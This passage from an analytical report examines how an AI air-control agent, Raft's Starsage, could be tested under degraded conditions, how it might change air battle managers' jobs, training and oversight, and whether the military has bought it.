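When a data link is lost, the software should stop treating old positions as current. If the AI model runs in a distant data center, evaluators should cut that connection too and time how long a local program or a person takes to take over. When the rules of engagement change, they should record the last call that follows the old rules. If "hostile" now requires a second form of identification, one call under the old definition could clear a pilot to fire when the commander no longer allows it.

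These conditions can also occur together. Jammed radio, overlapping calls, false tracks, imitated voices, lost links and changed rules can each be present or absent, which makes 64 combinations. Six well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions with both present, both absent, and each present without the other. The Department of Defense's manual lists such combinatorial testing as a method, but the AI guidebook warns that it may not reveal the full range of a machine-learning system's behavior. Red teams would still have to search for dangerous combinations of three or more conditions.

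Deception tests already have some official backing. The manual calls for tests of evasion (deceiving the system during use) and data poisoning (corrupting the data used to train or test it). A law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) requires a security policy that covers poisoning and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get a model past its safeguards. The law also requires the defense secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests. In March 2026 the Pentagon issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development (Jamison, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, 2026).

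### Gaps in the guidance and testing after updates

Official guidance describes many of the right tests, but it might not require them for an AI controller. The autonomous-systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act. *DoD Manual 5000.101* excludes generative AI, although it tells testers to plan for hallucinations. The AI guidebook covers machine learning but calls testing of generative AI "still in its infancy", and it treats programs with only human-written rules as ordinary software. Which documents apply to Starsage depends partly on design details that Raft has not disclosed. For example, the manual could cover a speech recognizer trained on labeled recordings but not the language model that interprets its transcript.

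The rules may also change soon. DOT&E said in March 2026 that it and its partners would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law also requires a Pentagon team to develop a department-wide framework with performance standards and testing procedures for AI models.

Frequent updates would make test results go out of date sooner. An AI strategy the Pentagon issued in January (Department of War, 2026) calls for the latest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to faster fielding, and sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by law. O'Brien warns that small changes to a system can noticeably affect its performance, and recommends repeating experiments after updates.

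Evaluators could practicably repeat the first stage within 30 days. If 430 recorded missions last an hour each, 20 copies of the software could replay them all in about 22 hours. Evaluators would need to keep adding new recordings, because developers who repeatedly see the scores can end up fitting the software to the hidden test. Neither live flights nor simulator trials with hundreds of missions could keep up with monthly updates. A sensible rule would keep the old version in service until the new one had passed tests on the recordings and a smaller set of simulator missions. It would also require new live flights after any change to the software's speech recognition, track merging or how it uses the word "hostile".

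Measuring all this also takes staff. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February.

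## What such systems would change in the air battle manager's job

An AI agent for every fighter pilot would mostly add a service that no human provides now, because the Air Force has too few air battle managers to give each pilot a personal controller in a large battle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Total Force Airmen and Guardians by Air Force Specialty Code (AFSC)*, a table that was online by April 2024, lists 1,773 air battle managers across the active Air Force, the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve. It lists 3,740 fighter pilots, about two for every battle manager.

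### Numbers and training

The best official figure for battle managers in the active force alone dates from about January 2017, when the U.S. Air Force's *Snapshot of the Air Force* counted 1,393 up to the rank of lieutenant colonel, or 2.3% of active officers. The officer corps was almost the same size in September 2025, at 61,437, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *2026 USAF & USSF Almanac* (2026). If the battle managers' share has not changed, about 1,400 are on active duty, but the service could have moved posts between specialties since 2017.

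New battle managers train with the 337th Air Control Squadron at Tyndall Air Force Base, Florida. The school cut its basic course from 175 training days to 135, partly by having students learn more on their own (Ley, *Optimizing ABM syllabus saves time, empowers students*, 2019). According to Beavers (2024), the class that graduated in April 2024 trained for seven months and was the first to combine Air Force and Marine officers.

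According to Duell (2023), the school trains about 160 battle managers a year. At that rate, replacing all 1,773 current battle managers would take 11 years, so the field would recover slowly from a cut. If the Air Force halved the intake for five years because software seemed to be taking over the job, it would train 400 fewer people, more than a fifth of the current total. The shortage would later reach the ranks that instructors come from.

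Besides officers, the Air Force has enlisted weapons directors, who control aircraft from the ground. In October 2023 the school graduated its first class of them in more than 22 years. The restart suggests that the Air Force wanted more controllers, but it does not prove a shortage. There appears to be no recent public figure for the number of vacant battle-manager posts.

### Where battle managers will work

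Changes in the aircraft fleet may affect the job sooner than software does. At a symposium in about 2023, a panelist named Penney said that Air Force posts "are tied to our platforms", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Penney warned that the wait for the E-7 Wedgetail, the radar aircraft due to replace the E-3, might leave key groups of battle managers "with no option except to get out". At the time, the magazine expected the first E-7 in 2027.

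*Air Battle Manager*, an unofficial careers page on HonestMOS that was online in September 2026, describes the E-3 as retiring through about fiscal year 2029 and the E-7 as funded but two years late. A two-year delay from 2027 would put the first E-7's arrival in about 2029, as the last E-3s leave. These dates need confirmation from a budget document, because an unofficial site is weak evidence for a fleet plan.

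The Air Force began prototyping the ground-based Tactical Operations Center-Light in 2022. In early 2025, program manager Steve Ciulla told DefenseScoop that work to acquire the next version should start by that summer and that the service wanted more kits around the world. The latest public delivery count appears to be the 16 kits reported at that time.

If the E-3 fleet shrinks before the E-7 arrives, more battle managers will presumably work from these kits. Starsage has already connected to two of them, so they would be an obvious place to install it. But an E-3 carries its own radar, while a crew using a ground kit depends more on data from elsewhere, which an enemy can cut off. Working from the ground would also narrow the gap between officers and enlisted controllers, since an instructor told Duell that the biggest difference between them is that battle managers are aviators.

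### Which tasks software has done

The table covers both Starsage's tests and the Air Force's other experiments.

| Task | What software has done in tests | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Count the force at check-in | Starsage announced that the minimum force was present | Monitored |
| Describe the enemy | Starsage gave a picture call from simulated data | Monitored |
| Keep the list of friendly forces current | A tool updated it automatically | Decided how to use the forces |
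| Match weapons to targets and write plans | Several tools ranked options and drafted plans | Checked, corrected and chose |
| Assign aircraft | Starsage tasked friendly aircraft in a simulation, by Raft's account | Oversaw the software |
| Keep real aircraft apart | Nothing published | All of it |
| Commit fighters and authorize engagements | Nothing published | All of it, with delegated authority |

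Raft has published no test of the tanker management it advertises.

The tool that updated the list of friendly forces was part of an experiment at Nellis. Henley's *Capstone 2025* reports that operators there also noticed faults in the targeting recommendations of another tool, Maverick. They told it what to prioritize, and its recommendations became more accurate. The staff used the same scenario, targets and Air Tasking Orders on each of the five days, but made the conditions more complex. The operators may therefore have tuned Maverick to one set of targets, and the improvement might not carry over to another.

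Adjusting a program's priorities is a new task for battle managers, but it depends on skills they already use. An operator who had never ranked targets by hand would have had trouble seeing that the recommendations were wrong.

### Raft's two messages

Raft says three times on its product page that Starsage will let battle managers "focus on strategy". It also promises there to automate tactical control while "minimizing human intervention". In a company announcement (Raft, 2025), chief product officer Trey Coleman spoke of using AI for "battle management functions that previously required an entirely human work force".

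Both messages can be true, because a workforce that is no longer entirely human may still employ the same number of people, each with more time to think. The messages conflict when the Air Force must decide how to use the time saved, because it cannot both give battle managers those hours for strategy and cut the hours from the payroll.

"Strategy" is also an odd word for this job, since commanders and the air operations center plan the campaign. The closest a battle manager comes to it is thinking ahead within a mission, such as working out which flight will run short of fuel first or what to offer a commander if the strike has to change. The Air Force wants software to do part of that too. Colonel Ohlund told Henley that battle managers cannot order a space or cyber operation themselves, but they prepare the options for a general, as a good staff officer would. "We want the computers to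 do that work," he said. If Starsage made the routine radio calls and other tools drafted the options, battle managers would mainly check the software's work, choose among the options and be responsible for the result.

### What serving battle managers have said

The most striking claim by a serving battle manager still comes from Captain Sochia, who said that the tool in the MASH experiment allowed five or six taskings in the time of one. This is one person's account in an Air Force press release, and it is imprecise, because Sochia then said the tool allowed "five or more additional taskings", which would make at least six.

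Doing one task five times faster speeds up the whole job by much less. If such taskings took up a hypothetical 30% of a crew's time, doing them five times faster would free 24% of the crew's total time. The crew would still spend the other 70% on radio calls, refueling and everything else.

Captain Mohan and Lieutenant Nguyen, who took part in earlier experiments, also found the tools useful but imperfect. In their published remarks, they and Sochia discuss how well the software works but not how it will affect their careers. Serving officers are also unlikely to criticize their own service's experiments harshly in public.

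### Fewer managers, more aircraft or more supervision

The Air Force could use the software to cut posts. The case is strongest in quiet periods, when a controller mostly checks in flights and repeats the air picture. But a crew has to be large enough for its worst hour, when flights arrive with fewer aircraft than planned, a data link fails and two enemy groups appear at once. That is also when people are most likely to have to take over work from the software. Planners cannot judge how small a crew could safely be until someone publishes how often the software fails or needs a person to take over.

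If air battle manager posts are tied to aircraft, retiring the E-3 could eliminate jobs regardless of what the software can do. Officials might then cite AI as the reason the Air Force can manage without those jobs.

The same number of battle managers could also handle more aircraft, including uncrewed ones. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* announces production contracts with six companies for software to fly uncrewed combat aircraft. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won production options to speed up delivery.

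If each of the four pilots in Hatchet flight led two uncrewed jets, Anvil would still talk to four people, so the radio work would hardly change. But Anvil would have 12 friendly tracks to identify and keep apart instead of four. Software that maintains tracks would help most with this. The work would grow much more if Anvil commanded the uncrewed jets directly, as the battle manager did in Lockheed Martin's 2024 demonstration.

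Battle managers could also spend most of their time supervising agents, as the one in the August test apparently did. This might not reduce the number of people needed. In the earlier example, one person could follow at most 58% of what eight agents said. Two supervisors with four agents each could follow at most 78%, because fewer voices would overlap. They would still miss some calls, and one human controller might have served the same eight pilots alone. Fewer supervisors would be enough only if they checked just the "hostile" calls or if the agents proved reliable enough to leave alone. Even with enough supervisors, automation bias would weaken their oversight.

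Over the next few years, the Air Force seems more likely to give each manager more aircraft and more supervisory work than to use software to justify deep cuts in the number of managers. It is adding uncrewed aircraft that someone has to coordinate, and no public evidence shows that any of these tools can do the job unattended. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that tests many of them, told DefenseScoop in early 2025 that the software "still has gaps that humans must perform". The tools have improved since then, but there is no public information on how much.

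Supervision would also change how a battle manager makes decisions. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) describe a shift in commercial AI from databases that only store information to ones that reason about it. They say this shift changes how people make decisions and exercise authority. Ohlund wants computers to produce a "menu of decisions" for commanders. A battle manager who chooses well from such a menu may still miss a better option that the software left out.

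### How juniors would gain judgment

New controllers also practice by making routine calls. Suppose a junior battle manager makes 4,000 picture calls in the first two years, and 80 of them (2%) are hard because friendly and enemy aircraft are close together. If software takes over nine in ten calls at random, the junior makes 400, of which only about eight are hard. If the software still takes nine in ten but leaves every hard call to the junior, the junior handles all 80 of the calls most likely to get someone killed, with only 320 easy ones to learn on.

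No published study appears to have measured whether battle managers lose skill, or fail to gain it, when they work with AI. The risk is plausible because the basic course is short and beginners have to learn much of the job in their first unit.

One remedy would be to have juniors write down their own picture before they see or hear the software's. They would practice forming a judgment, and an instructor could compare both pictures with the true positions. This would work in a simulator or when the air is quiet, but it would be too slow in a fight.

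Units could also fly some missions with the software switched off, which would keep crews ready to take over when it failed but reduce the hours it saved. If a crew worked one mission in five by hand, the 24% saving in the earlier example would fall to about 19%. The Air Force would do well to plan for this smaller saving from the start, because busy units can easily cut practice time.

AI might help teach junior controllers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool for reviewing missions with Air Force pilots, and a similar tool could review a junior controller's calls after each flight. The developers acknowledge that hallucinations and bias affect their system. An instructor would have to check a similar tool's comments, or beginners could learn its mistakes.

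### Whether anyone has bought Starsage

No public record appears to show that the Air Force or the Navy has bought Starsage for regular use, or put it into service, since the August 2025 test. In May 2026 Raft's website listed three products, the Raft Data Platform, the Raft AI Mission System and the Raft Application Platform, but not Starsage, though it still carried the May 2025 press release about it. Raft may have canceled Starsage, renamed it, left it off a list of finished products because it was a prototype, or merged it into the AI Mission System, which had worked alongside it at the first DASH experiment.

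Raft also received an Air Force order called "Black Label" in January 2026, worth up to $33.2 million over four years and eight months, according to HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts. The government had committed just under $1 million of that by the end of the month. The record does not include a product name, so it is not evidence that the Air Force bought Starsage.

Raft's 2026 announcements feature its other software. In June Raft (2026) reported that the Data Platform and the AI Mission System had shared data between Army and joint systems in an Army demonstration. In July the Space Force chose the same two products for a prototype battle-management system in its Kronos program. According to Raft (2026), several AI agents will help plan missions, draft courses of action, watch for deviations and re-plan. This is closer to what the DASH tools do than to talking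 with fighter pilots. On 3 December Raft (2026) announced that it had been selected for another Space Force effort, Project Hydra.

By then Raft belonged to Leonardo DRS, a US defense company that makes sensors and military computers. Leonardo DRS agreed in July to buy Raft for $450 million in cash, as Jamison reported in *Leonardo DRS Signs $450M Agreement to Acquire Raft* (2026), and announced on 30 November that the purchase was complete, according to Targeted News Service. CPM Defence Network's *Leonardo DRS übernimmt Raft zum Ausbau von Missionssoftware und KI-gestützten Fähigkeiten* (2026) gives the buyer's reasons as data fusion, decision support and a larger presence in the Air Force and Space Force. The price covers all of Raft's business, so it is weak evidence of demand for an AI air controller. Leonardo DRS could build Starsage into a larger product, sell it separately or stop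 developing it.
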